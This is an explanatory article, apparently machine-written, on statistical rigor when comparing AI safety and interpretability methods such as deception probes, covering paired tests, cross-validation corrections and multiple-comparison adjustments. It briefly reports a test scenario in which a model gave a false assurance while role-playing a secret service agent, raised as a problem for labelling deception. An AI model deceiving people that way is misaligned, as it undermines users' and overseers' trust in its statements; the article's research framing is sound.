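# Statistical rigor in small comparisons of AI safety and interpretability methods

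## What a claim that one method beats another has to show

Much research on AI safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) compares methods. A team develops a new way to detect deception, explain a behaviour or block an attack, tests it against an older way on a few dozen or a few hundred examples, and reports that the new one scored higher. Scores on so few examples vary by chance, and this variation has several sources. Statistical methods estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce, but the right statistical method depends on exactly what the team is claiming.

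### Probes, features, circuits and attacks

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, then averages these sums over the text and raises a flag when the average passes a threshold. The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a full language model does, using a small fraction of the compute. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) make a probe for deception by giving a model the same factual statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once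 with an instruction to be deceptive, and fitting a logistic regression that tells the two sets of activations apart.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many thousands, in the hope that people can name each one. Researchers can train a probe on these features instead of the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) did this with 16 or 128 features at a time.

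A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with a particular behaviour, such as choosing the verb form that agrees with a noun. To find one, they run the model on a prompt, replace one component's value with the value it would take on an altered prompt, and measure how much the output changes. They average these effects over many prompts and keep the parts with the largest average effects. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit is therefore an estimate from a finite sample of prompts, and that a different sample may yield a different circuit.

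The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attempts to elicit forbidden behaviour that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or another language model (an LLM judge).

### Two probes and 200 transcripts

Take an invented case. A team has 200 transcripts of a model's conversations, and experts have labelled half of them deceptive and half honest. The team also has two recipes for making a deception probe, each a choice of training data, instructions, layer and settings. It trains one probe by each recipe and runs both on all 200 transcripts. Probe A classifies 156 correctly (78%) and probe B 144 (72%). These are realistic figures: Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, report 70 to 80% for probes on models above 7 billion parameters, and over 90% on the reasoning versions of those models. (Many papers report AUC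 instead of accuracy. It is the chance that a probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork.)

"A beats B" can mean that A did better on a given set of 200 transcripts, which we can check by counting. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call such a statement descriptive and give the example of two attack methods with success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. The first rate is higher, but calling the first method superior requires inferring how the two would compare on attacks that nobody ran.

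For the probes, that inference can be about the trained probes or about the recipes that produced them. The first inference is that probe A will also do better on transcripts the team has not seen. The second is that recipe A would usually give the better probe if someone repeated the work with fresh training data and a new random seed. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference with two products. A firm that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells ships one finished classifier and wants the most accurate one it can find. A firm that sells a mail program that learns to recognize each user's junk mail ships the learning algorithm, so it has to know how well that algorithm does on training data the firm will never see. A company about to deploy a probe is like the first firm, while a paper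 that recommends a method to other researchers makes a claim about the recipe, which is harder to support.

| What "A beats B" means | What could have come out differently |
|---|---|
| Probe A did better on these 200 transcripts | Wrong labels, or a judge's wrong verdicts |
| Probe A will do better on new transcripts | Also the choice of test transcripts, and the text the model happened to generate in them |
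| Recipe A makes better probes | Also the training sample, the random seed and the tuning |

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several of these sources on five deep-learning tasks. They varied one source at a time and held the rest fixed, with 200 repeats for each source within training. Resampling the data changed the scores most. New starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and a new hyperparameter search produced about as much as new starting weights.

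The balance between sources of variation may be different for probes. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, against 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of training facts. Those shares depend partly on how widely they varied each choice (they tried only three layers). If recipes A and B differ in their instructions as well as in the technique being tested, the 6-point difference may come from the instructions. Kramár and colleagues also saw high variance between probes that differed only in their random starting point (the seed), especially among non-linear probes. If a team tries many seeds or settings and reports the best score, that score is partly luck, and the resulting excess is known as selection bias.

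### How much of the 6 points could be luck

If the team repeatedly drew new sets of 200 transcripts, probe A's accuracy would scatter around its true value. The standard error is the typical size of that scatter. For a proportion p on n independent items it is √(p(1−p)/n), which gives 2.9 percentage points for A and 3.2 for B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The interval is 72.3% to 83.7% for A and 65.8% to 78.2% for B.

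The two intervals overlap, and the interval for the difference includes zero under the usual formula for independent scores. That formula takes the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, which is 4.3 points, and gives an interval from −2.5 to 14.5. A reader might therefore call the comparison a draw.

That formula assumes that A and B were tested on different transcripts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the situation to two exams. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The same gap would be stronger evidence that the second candidate is better if both had taken the same exam. A paired comparison therefore scores both methods on the same items and analyses the differences item by item. Suppose both probes are right on 136 of the transcripts and both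 are wrong on 36, while on the other 28 only A is right on 20 and only B on 8. Each transcript scores +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is still 6 points, but its standard error is now 2.6 points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 11.1.

The reason lies in a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends to people who evaluate language models:

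Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when both methods tend to fail on the same items. In the example, the sum is 0.1716 + 0.2016 − 0.2368 = 0.1364, little more than a third of the unpaired variance. To match that precision with separate test sets, the team would need about 547 transcripts for each probe. If the probes' mistakes were uncorrelated, the covariance would be zero and pairing would not reduce the variance. With equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of only a third because of an arithmetic error, since 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 is 1/12, not 1/9. On HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points to pass the usual threshold without pairing, and typically by 8 with pairing.

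That threshold is used in a significance test, which starts from a null hypothesis, here that A and B are equally accurate over the whole population of transcripts. If that is true, each of the 28 disagreements is equally likely to favor A or B. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. For a 20 to 8 split, counting lopsided results in either direction, it is about 0.04. McNemar's test, which Dietterich describes, gives nearly the same answer with a short formula, (|20 − 8| − 1)² / 28 = 4.32. Any value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean there is a 4% chance that the probes are equally accurate, because the calculation assumes that they are.

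The false positive rate, or Type I error rate, is how often a test finds a difference when the two methods are equal. Acting on every p-value below 0.05 holds that rate at 5% only if the test accounts for every source of variation that bears on the claim. Power is how often a test detects a difference that exists. If A's true lead is 6 points, the paired analysis will detect it in about 63% of such studies and the unpaired one in about 28%. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, which would take about 300 transcripts even with pairing. For an evaluation of 198 questions with one sampled answer each, Miller estimates that a paired test has 80% power only for leads of about 13 points or more. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated reporting the better of two single runs without a test, requiring a lead about as large as typical published improvements. This gave false positives about 10%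 of the time and missed roughly 75% of the improvements worth having.

The test supports the claim that probe A beats probe B, but not that A's training recipe beats B's, because the calculation included only one training run per recipe. If retraining on fresh data with a new seed shifts a probe's true accuracy by a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap between two independently trained probes has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, before counting any error from the test items. Adding the test items' standard error of 2.6 points brings the total to 5.0, and the interval for the difference between recipes runs from −3.8 to 15.8 points. Even with unlimited test transcripts, the interval would still include zero, because training variation alone extends it 8.3 points on either side of the 6-point gap, so the team has to retrain the probes to support a claim about the recipes.

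A team often has no more labelled data for retraining, so it uses cross-validation. It splits its 200 transcripts into ten folds of 20, trains each recipe on nine folds, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every fold has been used once for testing. This gives ten differences between the recipes' scores, one from each round of training. But any two training sets share 160 of their 180 transcripts, so the ten differences are correlated (the fold correlation), and a statistical test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty.

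### Why the samples stay small

The obvious remedy is more data, which is often available for everyday concepts. The 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled have 1,945 test examples on average and never fewer than 100. Deception is harder to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, because the label is a claim about what the model believes and wants. In one test scenario, a model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance and with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The benchmark's rules would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the scene for real. To settle such a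 case, someone has to vary the scenario and watch how the behaviour changes, which takes hours of paid expert time for a single kind of example. If the experts still disagree, collecting more transcripts won't resolve how to label them.

Dangerous behaviour is also rare, at least in models trained to be helpful and honest. If a model deceives in one conversation out of a thousand, a team must screen about 100,000 conversations to collect 100 cases. Many researchers therefore write scenarios that provoke the behaviour, which again raises the question of whether the model is only playing a part. The labour of building items limits the size of AI agent tests, since each item is a long task in a working environment. Wang notes that leading agent evaluations often have fewer than 1,000 questions, and that Terminal-Bench, one of the best known, has fewer than 100.

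Models are even scarcer. A probe or circuit is specific to one model, so the sample size for a claim about language models in general is the number of models studied, which is usually tiny. Natarajan and colleagues did most of their work on one model and repeated the analysis of variance on a second. Kantamneni and colleagues used two models, and Méloux and colleagues used three. Adding a model takes more than rerunning the code because, as Smith and colleagues warn, a scenario that elicits deception from one model may elicit quite different behavior from another.

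Repeated training takes computer time. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours to repeat a whole procedure 100 times with a new search for settings each time, and 21 hours to do so when they reused the results of one search. Their models were small by present standards. A linear probe takes little compute to train once the activations are on disk, so a team comparing probes has little excuse for a single run. A team comparing two methods of safety training has to train a language model again for every repeat, and may have enough compute for only two or three.

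Pooling results from independent replications could make up for small studies, but such replications seem to be uncommon. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked through ten alignment papers for any independent check of the central claim, such as a replication or an outside audit, and found none. Ten papers is a small sample, so the 95% interval for the share of papers with such a check extends up to 27.8%.

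## 1998 to 2004: why ordinary tests fail on cross-validation results

Cross-validation gives the team a list of differences in accuracy, one for each split of its transcripts. The natural next step is a paired t-test on that list. The test divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of their number. It then compares the result, t, with Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The weight of the tails depends on the degrees of freedom, which equal the number of differences minus one. With ten differences, a t above 2.26 or below -2.26 gives a p-value below 0.05.

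The t-test assumes that the differences are independent, but in cross-validation they are not. Between 1998 and 2004, a few researchers measured how much this distorts the test's results, proposed a correction, and proved that no estimate of the variance can be right on average for every kind of data.

### Five tests on methods of equal accuracy

Measuring a test's false positive rate requires two methods known to be equally good. Dietterich built such pairs in two ways and ran five tests on samples of 300 examples, with a target false positive rate of 5%.

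| Test | How it uses the data | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of proportions | One split, with two thirds for training; treats the two error rates as independent | Too many in some artificial cases, acceptable with real algorithms |
| McNemar's test | The same single split; counts the items on which only one method is right | Never above 5% |
| Resampled t-test | 30 random splits, and a t-test on the 30 differences | Far above 5% |
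| Ten-fold t-test | Ten-fold cross-validation, and a t-test on the ten differences | Up to twice the target |
| 5×2 test | Five rounds of two-fold cross-validation | Acceptable |

Dietterich's first experiment simulated the errors of two algorithms without training either. He gave each item in an invented population one probability of being misclassified by algorithm A and another for algorithm B. A erred three times as often as B on half of the population, and B erred three times as often as A on the other half. Their overall error rates were equal, but a sample with too many items from one half favoured the algorithm that did better on that half. The resampled t-test, then the most popular test in machine learning, produced significant results from this chance imbalance because all 30 splits came from the same sample. The more splits he drew, the more often the result was significant. The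 difference-of-proportions test had essentially the same problem, since an unrepresentative sample makes the measured gap large. McNemar's test avoided it by comparing the gap with the number of items on which the two algorithms disagree.

The ten-fold t-test passed this first experiment, which did not model the effect of overlapping training sets. For the second, Dietterich used two real algorithms, the decision-tree program C4.5 and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new item the label of the most similar training example. On each task one algorithm was better, so he handicapped it until their average accuracies matched. On two tasks he distorted the nearest-neighbour classifier's measure of similarity, and on the third he added random errors to C4.5's answers. The ten-fold test now gave too many false positives, probably because the training sets overlapped. On the letter-recognition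 task, he also measured the correlation between folds directly. It was small but clearly different from zero, and it disappeared when the folds came from separate data sets.

His example of how folds become correlated uses two-fold cross-validation on a data set with one small cluster of unusual examples. If the whole cluster lands in one half, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the other half misclassifies all of it. When the halves swap roles, the cluster causes the classifier to misclassify ordinary examples nearby. Both folds then have high error rates, whereas splitting the cluster evenly lowers both.

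The ten-fold test had the most power of the four tests in the second experiment, and Dietterich thought it useful where missing a real difference would be worse than finding a false one. The other three tests missed even a 10-percentage-point difference in letter recognition about two thirds of the time. He called his conclusions tentative because they rested on two algorithms and three data sets, except for his conclusion that nobody should use the resampled t-test.

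### The 5×2 test

Dietterich traced the worst t values in cross-validation to the average difference on top of the fraction, which was sometimes far from the truth. He therefore replaced it with the difference from a single fold. In his 5×2 test, a team divides its data in half at random, trains both recipes on the first half and tests them on the second, and then swaps the halves. This gives two differences, d₁ and d₂, and an estimate of their variance, s² = (d₁ − d₂)²/2. The team does this five times with new random halves and calculates

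t = (d₁ from the first round) / √((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5)

The 5x2cv paired t-test compares its result with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, where the 5% threshold is 2.57. Each round splits the data in half, so the two training sets don't overlap and the test sets are large. Dietterich chose five rounds by trial, because the variance estimate was too noisy with fewer and the dependence between rounds became a problem with more.

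Suppose the team with 200 transcripts gets these five pairs of differences, in percentage points: 5 and 2, 3 and 9, 5 and 5, 8 and 1, 4 and 7. The variances of the pairs are 4.5, 18, 0, 24.5 and 4.5. The square root of their average is 3.21, so t is 5/3.21 = 1.56, well below the threshold. If the 9 had come first, t would have been 2.80, and the team would have reported a significant difference from the same ten numbers.

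Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, also object that the first difference appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio does not follow the t distribution that Dietterich assumed, even in ideal conditions. One easy fix is to leave the first round out of the denominator and use four degrees of freedom. The test's low power is harder to fix, because the test estimates the lead from only one of the ten differences.

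### Why more splits make the ordinary test worse

The arithmetic behind the failures is short. Suppose the list holds J differences, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(average) = σ² (r + (1 − r)/J)

As J grows, the second term approaches zero while the first stays constant. No number of splits can bring the variance below rσ², because every split reuses the same random sample of examples.

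The t-test relies on the sample variance S², which measures how far the differences lie from their own average. If the examples happen to favour A, all the differences shift upwards together and their spread does not change. S² therefore averages σ²(1 − r), and the usual estimate of the variance of the average, S²/J, comes out at σ²(1 − r)/J. The true variance is larger by a factor of

1 + J r/(1 − r)

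For normally distributed differences with the same correlation between every pair, this factor determines how often a test with a nominal rate of 5% will give a false positive:

| Number of differences | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 5% | 43% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 79% | 85% |

With ten folds, a correlation of only 0.05 doubles the false positive rate, to about the highest rate Dietterich found. With a thousand differences and the same correlation, the test gives a significant result for equal methods in most studies.

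Nadeau and Bengio compare the splits to draws from a hat that contains every possible split of the data set. Drawing more often gives a better estimate of the average over the whole hat, and the ordinary standard error correctly measures the precision of that estimate. But the team wants to know about more than these 200 transcripts, and the ordinary standard error leaves out how much the average would change with another 200. Repeating the whole procedure with fresh splits and measuring the scatter of the results does not help, because every repeat draws from the same hat. Nadeau and Bengio show that this form of the bootstrap underestimates the variance by exactly the same factor as the ordinary calculation.

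### The corrected resampled t-test

If r were known, multiplying S² by 1/J + r/(1 − r) would give an unbiased estimate of the variance. Since a single data set does not reveal r, Nadeau and Bengio substitute a guess, namely the share of the data that goes into the test set, n_test/(n_train + n_test). With that value r/(1 − r) becomes n_test/n_train, and the standard error is

S √(1/J + n_test/n_train)

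The guess comes from pretending that a method's result on an item depends on the item and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. In that case two splits give correlated results only because their test sets share items. Two random test sets that each hold a tenth of the data share, on average, a tenth of their items, so r is 0.1. Nadeau and Bengio call the approximation "gross" but prefer it to assuming that r is zero. (A later Bayesian version of the test uses the same value.)

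They expected the guess to work for methods that change little when the training examples change, such as models with few parameters relative to the amount of data, and to work less well for decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A linear probe does not obviously belong in the first group. A probe with a weight for each of several thousand activations, trained on 180 transcripts, has far more parameters than examples, and its stability depends on how strongly training penalises large weights.

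To check the guess, Nadeau and Bengio generated 1,000 data sets for each of 14 artificial comparisons and measured r. When they held out a tenth of the data for testing, the guess was 0.1 and the measured correlation between differences was about 0.05 to 0.12, so the corrected test should be roughly right or slightly cautious. For the error rate of a regression tree on its own, however, r was between 0.11 and 0.19, so the corrected confidence interval would still be too narrow. When they held out half of the data, the guess of 0.5 was higher than the measured correlation for every comparison of two methods, in some cases about four times as high, which makes the correction safe but reduces the test's power.

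Nadeau and Bengio also ran the tests on samples of 300 letters. The corrected test came close to its nominal false positive rate, and it had more power than the 5×2 test even when they discarded 40% of the data to make the comparison fair. These experiments used small problems and simple algorithms. Simulations published in 2026 found settings in which the corrected test also fails.

Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for random splits drawn independently of each other, whose test sets can overlap, but most people use it for ten-fold cross-validation, where the test sets never overlap. If the choice of training examples made no difference, the ten folds would be independent, the ordinary t-test would be valid, and the correction would roughly double the estimated variance for no reason. When the choice does matter, the folds are correlated through their training sets, and the size of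 that correlation is unrelated to the argument that produced n_test/n_train. For a single round of ten folds, the correction is therefore a safety margin of about the right size, but it may be too large or too small.

The correction can easily change whether a difference is statistically significant. For example, two probes compared by ten-fold cross-validation on a larger data set of 1,500 transcripts might have an average difference of 0.025 (2.5 percentage points), with a standard deviation of 0.03 across the folds. The ordinary standard error is 0.03/√10 = 0.0095, which gives t = 2.64 and a p-value near 0.03. For the corrected test, J is 10 and n_test/n_train is 1/9, so the standard error is 0.03 × √(0.1 + 0.111) = 0.0138. This gives t = 1.81 and a p-value near 0.10. The corrected 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 5.6 points.

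Suppose the team repeats the cross-validation ten times, with new random folds each time, and the average and standard deviation of the 100 differences stay the same. The ordinary standard error falls to 0.03/√100 = 0.003 and t rises to 8.3, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence. A hundred rounds would give a t of 26. But the team has collected no new transcripts, and the formula counts each reuse of the old ones as new data. With ten rounds, the corrected standard error is 0.03 × √(0.01 + 0.111) = 0.0104, and t is 2.4. The corrected t cannot rise above 2.5, however many rounds the team adds.

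Even so, the corrected p-value has dropped from 0.10 to about 0.02. Some of that drop is legitimate, because averaging over ten divisions makes the result depend less on the luck of any one. The rest comes from using 99 degrees of freedom instead of nine, which is hard to justify when all 100 numbers come from ten divisions of the same transcripts. With nine degrees of freedom, the p-value would be 0.04. A result that changes this much with the number of divisions and the degrees of freedom is weak evidence, whichever side of 0.05 the p-value falls on.

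Nadeau and Bengio also proposed the conservative Z, a test that takes more computation but avoids guessing r. The team divides its 200 transcripts into two halves of 100 and runs the whole comparison separately in each, for example with 80 transcripts for training and 20 for testing. The two results are independent because they share no data, so half their squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance for training sets of 80. The team repeats this with other random halves and averages the estimates. Since results generally vary less when the training sets are larger, the estimate should be too high for the full data set, which makes the test conservative. In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, five to ten repeats were enough. That takes five to ten times as much computation as the corrected test, which is still little for linear probes on stored activations.

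### Why one data set cannot reveal its own variance

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a k-fold cross-validation score is unbiased under every possible distribution of the data. An unbiased estimator equals the true value on average over repeated data sets. A better formula therefore cannot, in general, remove the need for a guess.

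The core of the problem is that there are more unknowns than things to measure. Let each transcript contribute a difference of +1, 0 or −1, as in a paired comparison, and let μ be the true average difference. To estimate a variance, one multiplies these differences together in pairs and averages the products. Cross-validation offers three kinds of product:

- A difference multiplied by itself averages σ² + μ², where σ² is now the variance of a single transcript's difference.
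- The product of two differences from the same fold averages ω + μ², where ω is their covariance. It arises because the same trained probes scored both transcripts.
- The product of two differences from separate folds averages γ + μ², where γ is the covariance due to overlapping training sets.

The variance of the overall score is a weighted average of σ², ω and γ. With n transcripts in folds of m, the weights are 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. Because these add up to 1, the same weighted average of the three products gives the variance plus μ². Subtracting μ² would require a separate estimate of it, but every available product also contains a variance or a covariance, so there are only three measurable averages to determine four unknowns.

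If both the training and the test data happen to favour A, all ten folds lean towards A, just as they do when A is really better. For 200 transcripts in ten folds, the variance σ², the covariance within folds and the covariance between folds, γ, have weights of 0.5%, 9.5% and 90%, so even a tiny γ has a large effect. In the example of two probes and 200 transcripts, the probes disagree on 14% of transcripts, so σ² is about 0.14 and contributes 0.0007 to the variance of the score. A γ of 0.0008 would contribute about the same amount.

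Despite the theorem, an estimate can be biased and still useful, or unbiased for a restricted class of problems, and a team with enough data can use training sets that don't overlap. But a test based on a single k-fold run has to assume something about the covariance between folds. The ordinary t-test assumes it is zero, while the corrected test assumes a value determined by the sizes of the training and test sets, which is usually closer to the truth.

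### Whether a test repeats its verdict

A cross-validation result also depends on how the transcripts are divided into folds, which is usually random. *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms* (Bouckaert and Frank, 2004) argues that a good test should have a low false positive rate and high power, and should not depend strongly on this division. It defines a test's replicability as low if another random division of the same data often changes the outcome.

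Bouckaert (2004), in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, defines replicability as the probability that two runs of an experiment, on the same data with the same pair of algorithms, lead to the same verdict. If a fraction p of random divisions gives a significant result, the replicability is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. Repeating the experiment and counting how many pairs of runs agree gives an estimate. Suppose the team tries ten random divisions of its transcripts and seven give p-values below 0.05. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 agree on a difference and 3 agree on none. Two teams running the same code with different seeds would therefore agree an estimated 53% of the time (24/45), little more than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

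Bouckaert compared several ways of forming the sample of differences, using artificial data where the algorithms were equal and three sets where they differed. To most of these samples he applied Wilcoxon's rank test, which ranks the differences by size. It does not require a normal distribution, but like the t-test it assumes independence. In the table below, power is for the middle one of the three real differences, and the last column gives the lowest agreement between two runs in any of the four settings.

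| Sample of differences | Test | False positives | Power | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | Rank test | 14.8% | 48.0% | 67% |
| One round of k-fold cross-validation | Rank test | 11.0% | 45.8% | 73% |
| All folds from repeated rounds | Rank test | 55.2% | 88.0% | 81% |
| Averages over sorted rounds | t-test | 4.5% | 51.7% | 91% |

With a single round of cross-validation, two runs on the same data could disagree more than a quarter of the time. Using all the folds from repeated rounds improved the agreement, but it gave a significant difference between equal algorithms more than half the time, much as the formula for correlated differences predicts. Replicability is worth little by itself, because a test that always gave a significant difference would be perfectly replicable.

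The last method in the table did well on all three measures. It sorts the differences within each round from lowest to highest, then averages the lowest values across rounds, the second lowest, and so on, which reduces ten rounds of ten folds to ten numbers. An ordinary t-test on these has nine degrees of freedom. Averaging over rounds makes the estimate more stable but keeps the sample size at ten, so repetition cannot artificially produce significance. The evidence for the method is empirical, however. No derivation guarantees the 4.5%, and the training sets still overlap.

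High agreement also applies only to the data at hand. If probe A happens to do better on the 200 transcripts, a highly replicable test will favour A for nearly every way of splitting them, but a new set of transcripts could still reverse the result.

### What the cross-validated score describes

Cross-validation trains each recipe on less data than the team has, and the better recipe on a small training set may not be the better one on a larger set. In one of Nadeau and Bengio's letter-recognition comparisons, a decision tree and a handicapped nearest-neighbour classifier had equal error rates after training on 150 letters, but the tree's error rate was about 3 percentage points lower after training on 270. With 300 letters, a 5×2 test compares the methods at the first size and ten-fold cross-validation compares them at the second, so both tests could work correctly and give different answers.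 Dietterich conceded that none of his five tests addressed performance at the full sample size, which has to be inferred by assuming that the gap changes slowly as the training set grows.

The average accuracy of a training procedure can also differ from the accuracy of the final probe. After cross-validation, a team commonly trains that probe on all 200 transcripts and reports the cross-validated accuracy as the probe's own. *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) showed that, for linear regression fitted by least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other data sets of the same kind better than it estimates the error of the model fitted to the data at hand. The paper also found that the usual confidence intervals around cross-validated scores can contain the true error far less often than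 they should, because of the correlation between folds. It proposes nested cross-validation, which runs a further cross-validation inside each training set to estimate how far the score typically is from the truth.

The result is for linear regression and may not carry over exactly to probes, but it suggests that the method should depend on the claim. Cross-validation with a corrected test suits a paper that recommends a way of training probes. A company choosing between two finished probes would do better to apply McNemar's test to transcripts that neither probe was trained on. This requires no folds, so the company doesn't have to guess the correlation between them.

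## 2006 to 2017: many methods on many datasets

Papers usually compare more than two methods. A team with ten probe recipes has 45 pairs to compare (10 × 9/2). If all ten recipes are equally good, testing every pair at a 5% false positive rate will give about 2.3 significant differences on average. If the 45 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive (the family-wise error rate) would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%.

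The tests are not independent, because they share both methods and test items. If A beats B by 3 points and B beats C by 2, then A must beat C by 5. And if the 200 transcripts happen to suit recipe A, they raise its score in all nine of its comparisons. For ten equally good recipes with equally noisy scores, the chance of at least one false positive is about 63%. The average number of false positives is still 2.3, because averages add up whether or not the tests are independent. False positives therefore come in clusters, and a study that has any will have between three and four on average. One lucky draw of transcripts can make a recipe beat four others, just as it can make it beat one, so four wins are less convincing than they look. The same arithmetic applies when a team tries many settings of one method and reports the best.

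### Ranking methods across datasets

In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) reviewed five years of papers from a leading machine learning conference. Between a quarter and a half of the papers that compared classifiers used a statistical procedure to do so, and only a few each year corrected for the number of tests.

Demšar's own procedure uses one score per method per dataset, such as an average accuracy from cross-validation. The sample size is the number of datasets, regardless of how many examples each contains. Correlation between folds then matters much less, because the folds only make each score reliable, and the test relies on the variation between datasets. The resulting claim is about how two methods compare across tasks of some kind, rather than on one task.

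A t-test on these scores treats a 5-point lead on an easy dataset as equal to a 5-point lead on a hard one, and a single extreme dataset can dominate the average. Demšar therefore recommends comparing two methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Bouckaert applied to folds. Applied to datasets, the test ranks them by the size of the gap between the methods and adds up the ranks of those that each method won. His example compares a decision-tree program with one tuned setting to the untuned version on 14 datasets. The ranks sum to 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the untuned one. The smaller sum is below the critical value of 21, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

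The sign test is simpler still, but weaker because it only counts wins. With ten datasets, a method has to win on nine to be judged significantly better. Some researchers count only the wins that are significant on their own dataset, but Demšar objects that this discards evidence. If method A beat method B on a thousand independent datasets, never by a significant margin, nobody would attribute all thousand wins to chance.

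Even if A wins on every dataset, the result cannot be significant at the 0.05 level with fewer than six datasets. With five wins out of five, both tests give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625.

For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the k methods within each of the N datasets, with 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks. If the methods were equally good, all the averages would be close to (k + 1)/2. The test measures how far they spread:

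χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × (sum of squared average ranks − k(k + 1)²/4)

Suppose five probe recipes have average ranks of 1.8, 2.5, 2.9, 3.7 and 4.1 over ten datasets. Then χ² is 4 × (48.4 − 45) = 13.6, above the 5% threshold of 9.49, so the recipes are not all equal. To find out which ones differ, Demšar uses the Nemenyi test, which requires two average ranks to differ by at least the critical difference:

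CD = q √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

The constant q corrects for the number of pairs compared and is 2.728 for five methods at the 5% level. The critical difference (CD) here is 2.728 × √(30/60) = 1.93. Recipe A, with an average rank of 1.8, is significantly better than recipe E, at 4.1, because the difference of 2.3 exceeds the CD. Recipe A's lead of 1.9 over recipe D is just short of the CD, and no other pair comes close. Halving the CD would require four times as many datasets.

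The team would need a smaller lead if it had planned only to compare its new recipe A with the four older ones. With four comparisons instead of ten, q falls to 2.498 and CD to 1.77, so A also beats D. This only works if the team chose A before seeing the results. If it picks the top-ranked recipe from the results and then tests it against the rest, it has in effect made all ten comparisons.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

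The Nemenyi test has its correction built in, but other corrections work on any list of p-values. Suppose a team trains probes for ten behaviours, such as deception and flattery, and compares recipe A with recipe B on separate transcripts for each behaviour. This gives ten p-values, sorted here from smallest to largest, of which seven are below 0.05.

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
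|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.042 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

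The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here ten, and counts the two p-values below 0.005 as significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 0.05, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, points out that this holds even when the tests are dependent, although Demšar writes that the correction supposes independent hypotheses. Dependence only makes the correction stricter than necessary, and corrections suited to strongly correlated tests lose less power.

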